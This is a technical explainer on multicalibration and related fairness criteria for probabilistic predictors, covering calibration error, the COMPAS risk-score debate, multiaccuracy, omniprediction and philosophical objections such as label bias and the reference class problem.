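# Multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability and omniprediction: calibrated predictions for many overlapping groups

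## Calibrated forecasts and what they can hide

An algorithm that predicts probabilities is multicalibrated when its predictions match observed frequencies across the whole population and within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. Computer scientists proposed multicalibration in 2017 as a safeguard against discrimination by algorithms that learn from data. It has since led to outcome indistinguishability, a standard for judging whether predicted probabilities are a believable model of real events, and omniprediction, a way of training one predictor that can serve many different decisions. All of this work starts from calibration, a much older standard for weather forecasts, and from the ways a calibrated forecast can still mislead people who depend on it.

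### Predictions, outcomes and losses

An individual $x$ is the record an algorithm receives about a person, such as a patient's age and test results or a borrower's payment history. Each individual has an outcome $y$, which is 1 if some event happens (the borrower repays, the patient survives five years) and 0 otherwise. A predictor is a function $p$ that gives each individual a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that $y = 1$. An algorithm builds a predictor from a sample of past cases, each a pair $(x, y)$ whose outcome is already known.

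Behind the sample stands the true conditional probability,

$$p^*(x) = \Pr[\,y = 1 \mid x\,],$$

the chance of the outcome given everything in the record $x$. An algorithm that could learn $p^*$ would need no other standard of correctness, but usually it cannot, because the data contain only zeros and ones and never the values of $p^*$ themselves. With coarse records one can estimate $p^*$ by counting: take all past patients of the same age with the same shape of tumour and see what fraction survived. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, point out that counting breaks down once the record includes a genome or a browsing history, since every record is then unique and there is nobody to count.

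Most of machine learning gets around this by way of a loss function, a rule that gives the cost of a prediction or an action once the outcome is known. The algorithm looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss. A common choice is the squared loss, $(y - p(x))^2$, whose average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p^*(x))^2\big].$$

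Only the distance between $p$ and $p^*$ depends on the predictor, so lowering the total loss brings $p$ closer to $p^*$. But Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that we can estimate only the total loss from data. A large loss may mean that the outcomes are close to coin flips, or that they follow a pattern too complicated for the models under consideration.

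Loss functions also describe decisions. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is $q$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-q)$ for carrying the umbrella and $0.9q$ for leaving it at home, so carrying it is better when $q > 0.1$. Someone with different losses may have a different threshold. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. The same estimate of the probability that a person has an infectious disease may be used to decide whether they should go out for a stroll and whether they should go to work in a nursing home, and the losses from a mistake differ greatly between the two decisions.

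### Calibration and its measurement

Anyone who acts on $p(x)$ in this way treats it as a real probability. Calibration is the traditional test of whether it deserves that treatment. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v.$$

Calibration means that among the people who receive the prediction $v$, the outcome occurs for a fraction $v$ of them. The idea comes from forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) described a forecaster as well calibrated if events to which he assigns a probability of 30 percent occur 30 percent of the time in the long run. He cited Murphy and Winkler's earlier finding that experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole. Older papers sometimes called the same property "reliability" or "validity", according to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their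 Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025). The test appealed to Dawid partly because it compares forecasts with observed frequencies, so it requires no belief in a "true" probability of rain on a particular day.

A calibrated forecast is useful in practice because people can safely rely on it when making decisions, even if it is far from $p^*$. Rain falls on a fraction $v$ of the days when the forecast gives it probability $v$, so the umbrella calculation above still holds with $v$ in place of $q$. More generally, Gopalan and Hu prove that, for any set of costs, a person who sees only the forecast can do no better than to act as if it were the true probability. Conversely, a predictor with this property for every possible decision must be calibrated.

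Real predictors are rarely exactly calibrated. The usual measure of how far they fall short is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}(p) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)\,] - p(x)\,\big|\,\Big].$$

Suppose 600 people receive the prediction 0.2 and 150 of them have the outcome, a rate of 0.25. Another 400 people receive the prediction 0.5 and 160 of them have the outcome, a rate of 0.4. The gaps between prediction and rate are 0.05 and 0.1, and weighting each by its share of the population gives an ECE of $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.07$.

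The calculation is easy here because the predictor has only two outputs. Most predictors output thousands of different values, and few people share any one of them. Practitioners therefore sort the predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the average outcome. Overestimates and underestimates in the same bin then cancel, a weakness that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions alongside sampling error. ECE is also unstable, because a tiny change in the predictions can change it a lot. Gopalan and Hu take two equally common individuals, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. If both receive the prediction ½, the ECE is zero. If the first prediction is lowered by a tiny $\varepsilon$ and the second is raised by the same amount, the ECE jumps to $½ - \varepsilon$, because each prediction now applies to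 only one individual, whose outcome is certain.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, call ECE perhaps the most widely used measure of its kind, but they also state a limit on estimating the version with squared gaps. If a predictor's outputs cover an interval around ½ and nothing is assumed about the data, then for every estimation method there are data distributions on which the average estimate is off by about ⅛, however large the sample. Usable estimates exist under a smoothness condition that they consider mild in practice. A published ECE still depends on that unstated condition and on the number of bins.

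### What an average conceals

A predictor with an ECE of zero can still be useless for telling one person from another. Suppose 30 percent of a population has the outcome and a predictor outputs 0.3 for everybody. It is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome rate among those who receive that prediction is 0.3. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. The best possible predictor, $p^*$, is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone cannot distinguish it from one that contains no information about individuals. Two calibrated forecasters can also disagree about the same day, one putting the chance of rain at 60 percent and the other at 30, because each averages over a different set of days.

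A less extreme case matters more in practice. Suppose 1,000 patients all receive the prediction 0.3, and 300 of them have the outcome. Five hundred attend a clinic in the north of the city, where 100 have the outcome, a rate of 0.2. The other 500 attend a clinic in the south, where 200 have it, a rate of 0.4. On average, the prediction is 0.1 too high for the northern patients and 0.1 too low for the southern ones. These errors cancel, so the ECE over all 1,000 patients is zero, even though it is 0.1 within each clinic.

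The problem has little effect on the squared loss, which is 0.21 for the constant prediction of 0.3 and 0.20 for a predictor that gives 0.2 in the north and 0.4 in the south. It can have a larger effect on decisions. Suppose treating a patient who doesn't need it incurs a loss of 1, and not treating a patient who does incurs a loss of 3. Treatment is then worthwhile at a risk of 0.25 or more, so a doctor who trusts the constant prediction treats all 1,000 patients, 700 of them needlessly, for a total loss of 700. A doctor who treats only the southern patients incurs a loss of 300 from needless treatment there and another 300 from the 100 northern patients who needed treatment, for a total of 600. This is consistent with the guarantee about taking calibrated forecasts at face value, because no rule that uses the prediction alone can achieve a loss below 700. The better rule uses the patient's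 clinic, which was already in the record.

The error is easy to find once somebody looks because the two clinics are equally large, but an error in a small group is harder to find. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated overall but wrong for patients with an uncommon medical history. If these patients make up 2 percent of those with a given prediction, and their true rate differs from the prediction by 0.3, they shift the overall rate at that prediction by only 0.006. Nobody would notice that shift in a calibration plot for the whole population, even though the predictor is unreliable for these patients.

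### Risk scores and the fairness of groups

These weaknesses became a question of fairness between about 2016 and 2018, when predictors were already influencing loans, medical care and criminal sentences. Their use in courts drew the most public attention. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that judges in nine American states received computer-generated risk assessments during sentencing. ProPublica obtained the scores that COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk.

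Northpointe disputed the analysis, and other critics argued that calibration was the proper test of bias and that COMPAS passed it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that calibration within groups and equal error rates conflict except in special cases.

Both camps were comparing a few large groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers who used calibration as a fairness condition generally applied it to large and often disjoint groups defined by a few attributes, such as race or gender. The paper illustrates the danger with a mortgage lender. Members of a certain community are, on average, financially disadvantaged and unlikely to repay. An algorithm designed to maximise the lender's returns may focus on distinguishing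 good borrowers from bad ones elsewhere, where there is more money to make, and give everybody in this community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictor is perfectly calibrated within the community, but like the constant prediction of 0.3, it doesn't distinguish between members, and it shuts out all those who would have repaid.

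Criteria for yes-or-no decisions have a similar gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly and independently by race and by gender, and a classifier that accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it passes separate checks on race and gender even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

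One response is to give up on groups and protect each person directly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the leading version of this, now known as individual fairness, under which similar people must receive similar treatment. Formally, a classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability distribution over decisions, a metric $d(x, x')$ states how different two people are for the task at hand, and fairness requires

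$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \leq d(x, x'),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. Two applicants who are nearly identical by the metric must then have nearly the same chance of a loan. The protection is strong, but somebody has to supply the metric, and Dwork, Hardt and colleagues themselves describe access to one as among the most challenging aspects of the framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), later reduced the requirement to a small number of random samples from the metric. The price was a weaker guarantee, which compares similar subpopulations instead of similar individuals.

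Group criteria are easy to check but permit a good deal of unfairness, while individual fairness is strict and needs information that is seldom available. An obvious compromise is to apply the group criteria to many more groups. They cannot apply to all groups, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of functions of the protected attributes in advance, and require equal acceptance rates or equal false positive rates across every group that a function in the class picks out. The number of such groups grows quickly with the number of attributes, and the combinations of 20 yes-or-no attributes already define more than a million. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently reached the same compromise for predicted probabilities, with calibration as the criterion. Their collection may include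 any group that a computation of limited complexity can identify from the record, whether or not its definition mentions race or gender. The northern and southern clinics would qualify, and so would the creditworthy members of the disadvantaged community if the lender's data are rich enough to identify them.

The subject developed from three papers, all co-written by Omer Reingold. In November 2017 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael P. Kim, Reingold and Guy Rothblum posted a paper that introduced multicalibration and an algorithm for achieving it. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2018. In November 2020 Cynthia Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Gal Yona introduced outcome indistinguishability, which treats a predictor as a simulator of outcomes and requires that no test in a given class can distinguish its simulated outcomes from real ones. In September 2021 Parikshit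 Gopalan, Adam Tauman Kalai, Reingold, Vatsal Sharan and Udi Wieder introduced omnipredictors and proved that a single multicalibrated predictor can be used with a broad family of loss functions, including ones chosen after training.

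## What multicalibration requires

Multicalibration demands calibration inside every group in a collection chosen beforehand. Write $C$ for the collection and $S$ for one of its groups. A predictor $p$ is multicalibrated on $C$ if, for every $S$ in $C$ and every value $v$ that $p$ outputs for members of $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v,\ x \in S\,] = v.$$

The whole population normally counts as one of the groups, so multicalibration includes ordinary calibration. The constant prediction of 0.3 for the two clinics satisfies the condition for the population but fails once $C$ contains either clinic.

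The groups may overlap, but each person has only one prediction. Suppose a 70-year-old woman with diabetes receives 0.3. Among the women who receive 0.3, 30 percent must have the outcome, and the same must hold among the people over 65, the diabetics and the diabetic women who receive it. All these conditions can be met at once, however many groups $C$ contains. The true conditional probability $p^*$ meets them because people with $p^*(x) = v$ have the outcome with probability $v$ whatever else their records contain.

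### Two traits and four cells

The choice of groups matters a great deal, even with only two traits. Suppose traits A and B divide a population into four equally large cells, with these outcome rates:

| | Without B | With B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| With A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A predictor that gives everybody 0.3 is perfectly calibrated for the population and for all four single-trait groups (people with A, without A, with B and without B), but it is wrong by 0.2 in every cell. If $C$ also contains the four cells, and the record holds only the two traits, the only multicalibrated predictor is the one that outputs each cell's true rate, 0.1 or 0.5.

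The same thing can happen with any number of traits. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each record consists of $k$ random bits and the outcome is their parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The record determines the outcome, but predicting ½ for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated on the groups defined by fewer than $k$ of the bits, because the parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1 within each group. Checking every combination of $k - 1$ traits would therefore not reveal that the prediction for every individual is off by ½.

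### Which groups to include

Requiring multicalibration on every possible group is too demanding, because the predictor would have to equal the true probability $p^*$, which no algorithm can generally learn from a modest sample. To see why, let $S^+$ be the group of people whose true probability $p^*(x)$ is higher than their prediction $p(x)$. If $S^+$ belongs to $C$, the average of $p^*(x) - p(x)$ over its members must be zero. Every member has a positive difference, so the group must have no weight in the population. The same argument applies to the people whose predictions are too high.

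Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose a middle course, which they motivate with an imagined audit. An algorithm makes its predictions, the outcomes arrive, and an auditor then finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may just have been lucky, since one can always assemble a set of lucky people from a large population after the fact. They therefore hold the algorithm responsible for every set that somebody could have identified efficiently from the data in advance, and for no others. They call these sets computationally identifiable.

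What counts as efficient depends on the computations allowed. One choice is conjunctions of up to four attributes, such as "female, over 65, diabetic and a smoker". Another is small decision trees, which sort people by a short series of questions, each depending on the previous answer. A broader choice is all circuits up to some size, where a circuit is a network of simple logical operations on the record. A random subset of the population usually belongs to none of these classes, because the only way to describe it is to list its members.

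A larger $C$ gives a stronger guarantee, since a predictor that is multicalibrated on a collection is also multicalibrated on any part of it. But a larger $C$ also brings in smaller groups. Twenty yes-or-no attributes yield 77,520 conjunctions of exactly four attributes, each covering about 6 percent of the population if the attributes are independent and evenly split. Under the same assumptions, the million or so cells defined by all 20 attributes each cover only about a millionth. Stopping at four attributes keeps the groups large enough to study but can miss an error that appears only when five attributes combine, as the parity example shows.

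*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that researchers at Meta use to generate groups automatically. The method starts with the full population, picks an attribute at random, keeps the people on one side of its median, and repeats until the group approaches a minimum size, typically about ten people. It collects every group along the way. Each group corresponds to a path through a decision tree, so the method samples from a class of simple groups without listing them all.

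### How much error to allow

No algorithm that learns from a finite sample can meet the equalities exactly. Allowing an error of at most $\alpha$ for each group at each prediction is still too strict, so small groups and rarely used predictions need some kind of exemption. For example, if a group makes up 1 percent of a sample of 100,000 people and the predictor has 100 equally common outputs, only about ten members of the group receive each output. If their true rate is 0.3, the observed rate will typically miss it by about 0.14 through chance alone. With 1,000 people instead of ten, the typical error would be about 0.014.

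Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require every group to contain at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, and they allow the predictor to be arbitrarily wrong on up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group's members. Among the remaining members who receive the same prediction, the average error must be at most $\alpha$. In a version better suited to algorithms, they divide the predictions into intervals of width $\lambda$ and ignore any interval that holds less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the group. There are $1/\lambda$ intervals, so the ignored members add up to at most a fraction $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, for example, there are ten intervals, and ignoring those with less than 1 percent of the group excludes at most 10 percent of its members. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) similarly sets a minimum size for each piece into which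 the predictor divides the population.

In all these versions, the permitted error is relative to the number of people who receive the prediction. If it were relative to the whole population, a predictor could meet the requirement and still be completely wrong about everybody. For example, if the errors at each predicted value could add up to 1 percent of the population, a predictor could spread its outputs over 1,000 values, with 0.1 percent of the population at each, and never exceed the limit.

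Adding up the errors across predictions also closes the loophole, and needs only one parameter. In the 2026 definition by Casacuberta and colleagues, a predictor is multicalibrated with error $\delta$ if every function $c$ in $C$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y - p(x)) \mid p(x)\,]\,\big|\,\Big] \leq \delta.$$

For a group $S$, the function $c$ is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and the left-hand side equals the ECE within $S$ multiplied by the group's share of the population. The bound applies to every group, but it is looser for small ones. In the earlier example of the uncommon medical history, an error of 0.3 throughout a group of 2 percent contributes 0.006. A predictor with $\delta = 0.01$ can therefore be as wrong about this group as an ordinary calibrated predictor, and $\delta = 0.01$ places no limit on the error in a group of 1 percent. Keeping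 the ECE below $\varepsilon$ in every group with a share of at least $\gamma$ requires $\delta = \gamma\varepsilon$.

Guy and colleagues give small groups more weight. They divide each group's error by the noise expected if the predictions were perfectly calibrated, and report the largest result. The expected noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group of 2 percent has a weight of about 0.14 instead of 0.02, and an error of 0.3 throughout the group counts as about 0.04. In their experiments on two benchmark data sets, the measure was mostly noise without the weighting.

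### Weaker and stronger relatives

Multicalibration is the most demanding of four closely related conditions. If the whole population belongs to $C$, each condition in this table implies the ones above it:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in expectation | $\mathbb{E}[p(x)] = \mathbb{E}[y]$ |
| Multiaccuracy | $\mathbb{E}[p(x) \mid x \in S] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x \in S]$ for every $S$ in $C$ |
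| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Multiaccuracy, and $\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v$ for every $v$ |
| Multicalibration | $\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v,\ x \in S] = v$ for every $S$ in $C$ and every $v$ |

The constant prediction for the two clinics separates accuracy in expectation from multiaccuracy, since its average is right overall and wrong in each clinic.

Multiaccuracy corrects those averages but ignores how the predictions vary within a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a group whose members all have a true probability of ½. A predictor that gives half of them 1 and the other half 0 has the right average, although it has invented a distinction between people who don't differ. A multiaccurate predictor can even be useless for decisions when a simple and fairly good rule exists. Consider four equally common types of people:

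| Type | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Let $C$ contain the whole population, type 4, and the other three types taken together. The predictor is multiaccurate because the average prediction and the average outcome are both ½ in the population, both 0 for type 4 and both ⅔ for the other three. But half of the people who receive 1 have the outcome, and so do half of those who receive 0, so somebody who sees only the prediction can guess the outcome no better than by tossing a coin. The rule "yes, unless the person is type 4" is right for three quarters of the population. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, this failure can occur for any reasonable class of functions.

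They also show that calibration over the whole population is enough to repair it. Let $c(x)$ be a rule that takes values between −1 and 1, and measure its success by its correlation with the outcome, $\mathbb{E}[c(x)(2y - 1)]$. Multiaccuracy for $c$ allows us to replace $y$ with $p(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)(2y-1)] = \mathbb{E}[c(x)(2p(x)-1)] \leq \mathbb{E}\,|2p(x)-1|.$$

The rule that outputs yes (+1) when the prediction is at least ½ and no (−1) otherwise depends only on the prediction. Calibration therefore allows the same replacement, and the rule's correlation with the outcome is exactly $\mathbb{E}\,|2p(x)-1|$, so it does at least as well as every rule in $C$. Neither property is sufficient by itself. Calibration permits an uninformative constant prediction of ½, but multiaccuracy excludes it whenever some rule in $C$ is correlated with the outcome. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues introduced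 calibrated multiaccuracy in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2023) and found that it takes little more computation than multiaccuracy alone.

It still permits errors that multicalibration forbids. For example, suppose two equally large hospitals use the same blood test. The test is informative at the eastern hospital, but faulty equipment makes the results random at the western one. Half the patients at each hospital have a high result. The predictor gives 0.4 to patients with a high result and 0.2 to patients with a low one.

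| | Outcome rate among those given 0.2 | Outcome rate among those given 0.4 | Average outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| West | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The predictor is calibrated over all patients, and its average prediction of 0.3 is correct at each hospital, so it satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy. But it is wrong by 0.1 for every patient. At the treatment threshold of 0.25, every western patient should receive treatment, but a doctor who trusts the predictions will turn half of them away.

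The western patients all have the same risk, and the predictor treats them differently. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, show that a condition well short of full multicalibration prevents this. They require

$$\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,w(p(x))\,(y - p(x))\,] \approx 0$$

for every $c$ in $C$ and every weight function $w$ in some family. If the only weight function is the constant 1, the requirement is multiaccuracy. If the family contains a function for each small interval of predictions, equal to 1 on the interval and 0 elsewhere, it is full multicalibration. In between are polynomials of increasing degree, and the first step beyond multiaccuracy adds the weight $w(p) = p$. Within any group this gives $\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[p(x)\,p^*(x)]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

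$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] \leq \mathbb{E}[p^*(x)^2].$$

The averages of $p$ and $p^*$ already agree within the group, so the predictions cannot vary more than the true probabilities. If everybody in the group has the same true probability, they must all receive the same prediction. At the western hospital, the average squared prediction is 0.10 and the average squared risk is 0.09, so the predictor fails. A predictor that passes may still be miscalibrated at particular values. For example, if three equal parts of a group receive predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and have rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, the errors cancel under both weights.

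*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) studies a stronger condition called strict multicalibration. The averaged definition of multicalibration fixes a group and then adds up its errors over all predicted values, while the strict version takes the worst group separately at each predicted value before averaging. Rounding the outputs of a multicalibrated predictor makes it strictly multicalibrated on the same collection of groups, but with a considerably larger error.

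### From groups to functions

Much of what a record contains is numerical, such as age, income or the output of another model, and doesn't divide people neatly into members and non-members. Gopalan and colleagues extend multicalibration to such quantities in *Omnipredictors*. Let $C$ now contain real-valued functions $c(x)$, and consider the people who receive the same prediction $v$, known as a level set of the predictor. The predictor assigns each level set its own outcome rate, which makes it calibrated, and within each level set the covariance between $c(x)$ and the outcome must be close to zero:

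$$\mathrm{Cov}[\,c(x), y \mid p(x) = v\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,y \mid p(x)=v\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,c(x) \mid p(x)=v\,]\;\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,] \approx 0.$$

If $c$ is age, this means that among people with the same predicted risk, older people do not have the outcome systematically more or less often than younger people. The prediction already accounts for any linear relationship between age and the outcome.

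For a group $S$, with $c(x) = 1$ for members and 0 for others, the covariance works out as

$$\Pr[\,x \in S \mid p(x)=v\,]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v,\ x \in S\,] - v\big).$$

This is the group's calibration error under the original definition, multiplied by the group's share of the level set. So when $C$ consists of groups, the new definition agrees with the one from 2017 except in how it handles small groups. Small level sets also need an exemption, so Gopalan and colleagues require only that the absolute covariance, averaged over the population, be at most $\alpha$. This makes large covariances rare. For example, if the average is 0.001, at most 10 percent of the population can belong to level sets where the absolute covariance is 0.01 or more.

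The main benefit of the new form is that it extends automatically to linear combinations. The covariance of a weighted sum with $y$ is the weighted sum of the covariances:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big[\,w_0 + \sum_j w_j\,c_j(x),\ y\,\Big] = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}[\,c_j(x), y\,].$$

If a predictor is multicalibrated on $C$ with error $\alpha$, it is also multicalibrated on every linear combination of functions in $C$, with error at most $\alpha W$, where $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, excluding the constant $w_0$. The algorithm doesn't have to check the combinations, which include many common machine learning models, such as linear risk scores and the weighted sums of small decision trees that boosting algorithms produce.

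The guarantee also applies to a single group in $C$, treated as its own population, for functions in $C$ that are zero outside the group. The error bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the bound for a group with 2 percent of the population is 100 times the original $\alpha$.

Zero covariance rules out only linear relationships. Suppose equal numbers of people aged 20, 50 and 80 receive the prediction 0.3, and their outcome rates are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The covariance between age and the outcome is zero, yet the prediction is wrong at every age. To catch the error, $C$ would need age groups, or a function such as the squared distance from 50. The same thing happens in the four-cell example. Within its single level set, where everyone receives 0.3, neither trait covaries with the outcome, so no weighted sum of the two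 traits does either. The intersection of the traits is their product, which is not a weighted sum, and its covariance with the outcome is −0.05. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the two traits may therefore be wrong about their intersection unless $C$ contains the intersection.

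## Whether multicalibration makes predictions fair

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues offered multicalibration as protection against one kind of discrimination, and they doubted that any single definition of fairness could suit every situation. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some discrimination arises while an algorithm learns, even if its data are fair.
2. An algorithm can reasonably be held responsible for its errors on every group that it could have identified efficiently from those data.
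3. An algorithm that is right about all these groups cannot ignore the qualified members of a disadvantaged community.
4. The protection costs little accuracy.

Their mortgage example shows how the premises combine. Suppose 1,000 people from the disadvantaged community apply for a loan. Two hundred of them have always paid their rent on time, and 95 percent of those would repay. Of the other 800, 70 percent would repay, so the average for the community is 75 percent. The lender requires a predicted repayment probability of at least 0.85. A predictor that gives everybody 0.75 is calibrated within the community, and the lender rejects all 1,000. If $C$ contains the community members with a clean rent record, predictions for those 200 people must average 0.95, which rules this predictor out. No prediction can exceed 1, so more than two thirds of the 200 must meet the lender's threshold.

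### Injustice in the data

The guarantee covers only errors that the algorithm adds to its data. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a multicalibrated predictor reproduces the bias. Courts would like to know who will commit a crime, but their records contain arrests and convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can lead to more arrests for the same conduct. Suppose 20 percent of the residents in each of two equally large neighbourhoods use illegal drugs, and the police arrest half of the users in the first and a quarter in the second. A predictor of arrests that is multicalibrated on the neighbourhoods must average 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second. If it initially gave everybody 0.075, an algorithm that enforces multicalibration would raise the predictions in the first neighbourhood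 and lower them in the second, even though drug use is equally common in both.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and consider it "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They suggest predicting outcomes less prone to it, such as arrests for violent crime or missed loan payments.

Multicalibration does better when the outcomes are accurate and the bias is elsewhere in the record. For example, a Black defendant and a white defendant may have sold drugs equally often, but the Black defendant is likely to have more arrests, so a model that counts arrests will overestimate his risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel would include race in the model so it can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. Requiring multicalibration on groups such as "Black defendants with three or more drug arrests" has much the same effect.

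Even accurate outcome data can reflect past injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that members of the disadvantaged community may earn less because of historical discrimination. This would lower their true probability of repaying, $p^*$, which multicalibration takes as its benchmark. They also accept a criticism by Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), who objected to every fairness criterion that depends only on observed data, because such criteria ignore causes. Suppose that in each of two cities, the residents of one district default more often than other borrowers. In the first city they live there because landlords elsewhere refused them, and in the second because they wanted a short commute. If the records, predictions and outcomes are identical in the two cities, every test of calibration or error rates will give the same result in both, although only the residents in the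 first city were wronged.

### Who chooses the groups

Under the standard of efficient identification, nobody has to draw up a list of protected groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as an advantage, partly because singling out groups for special treatment can be illegal. But someone still has to choose how complex the groups in $C$ may be and which attributes the record contains.

Leaving out a sensitive attribute can hide a large error. COMPAS scores do not use gender, and women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. The expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 55 percent of women with a score of seven in Broward County reoffended, compared with about 65 percent of men. If the record contains neither gender nor anything closely related to it, no group in $C$ can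 separate women from men, and a predictor can be multicalibrated on $C$ while overstating women's risk. Multicalibration on men and women therefore conflicts with the common view that a fair algorithm should not use gender.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a simple case of this conflict. Everyone in room A has a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, everyone in room B has one that lands heads with probability 0.3, and the coins are unlabeled. Predictions must therefore depend on which room a person is in to be calibrated within each room. Hedden allows that this may be a genuine dilemma, but would sooner give up blindness to group membership than calibration.

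A more general objection comes from the philosopher Lily Hu. People often defend calibration within groups on the grounds that a score then "means the same thing" for everybody. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, imagines eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex, whose members all receive a score of 8, which stands for a probability of 0.8. One of these people is Emily, a white woman aged 20. She belongs to groups with different outcome rates:

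| Group with a score of 8 | Outcome rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, but that doesn't settle what it means for Emily. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and somebody has to decide which rate applies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Multicalibration on all eight groups would give Emily a score of 0.7. Hu replies that adding groups brings us closer to a solution but doesn't reach one, because another fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change the answer again, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group.

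The objection is strong against anyone who claims that a multicalibrated score is the right probability for Emily. But the argument of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues depends only on whether the algorithm overlooked something it could have found. It may have overlooked nothing it could have found, even though a richer record would change Emily's score.

Many groups that are easy to define are too small to measure. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 combinations of six traits, including ethnicity and nationality. They criticise Kearns and colleagues for multiplying each group's error by its share of the population, because this allows larger errors in small groups, which are often disadvantaged. The averaged definition of multicalibration has the same weakness, and the original definition exempts groups below a minimum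 size.

Himmelreich and colleagues also warn that weighting errors by group size can discourage data collection. Suppose a predictor is wrong by 0.4 throughout a group that makes up 1 percent of the data, so the error counts as 0.004. If the company collects more records and the group's share rises to 2 percent, the same error counts as 0.008. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.005 would pass the predictor before the company collected the extra records but fail it afterward.

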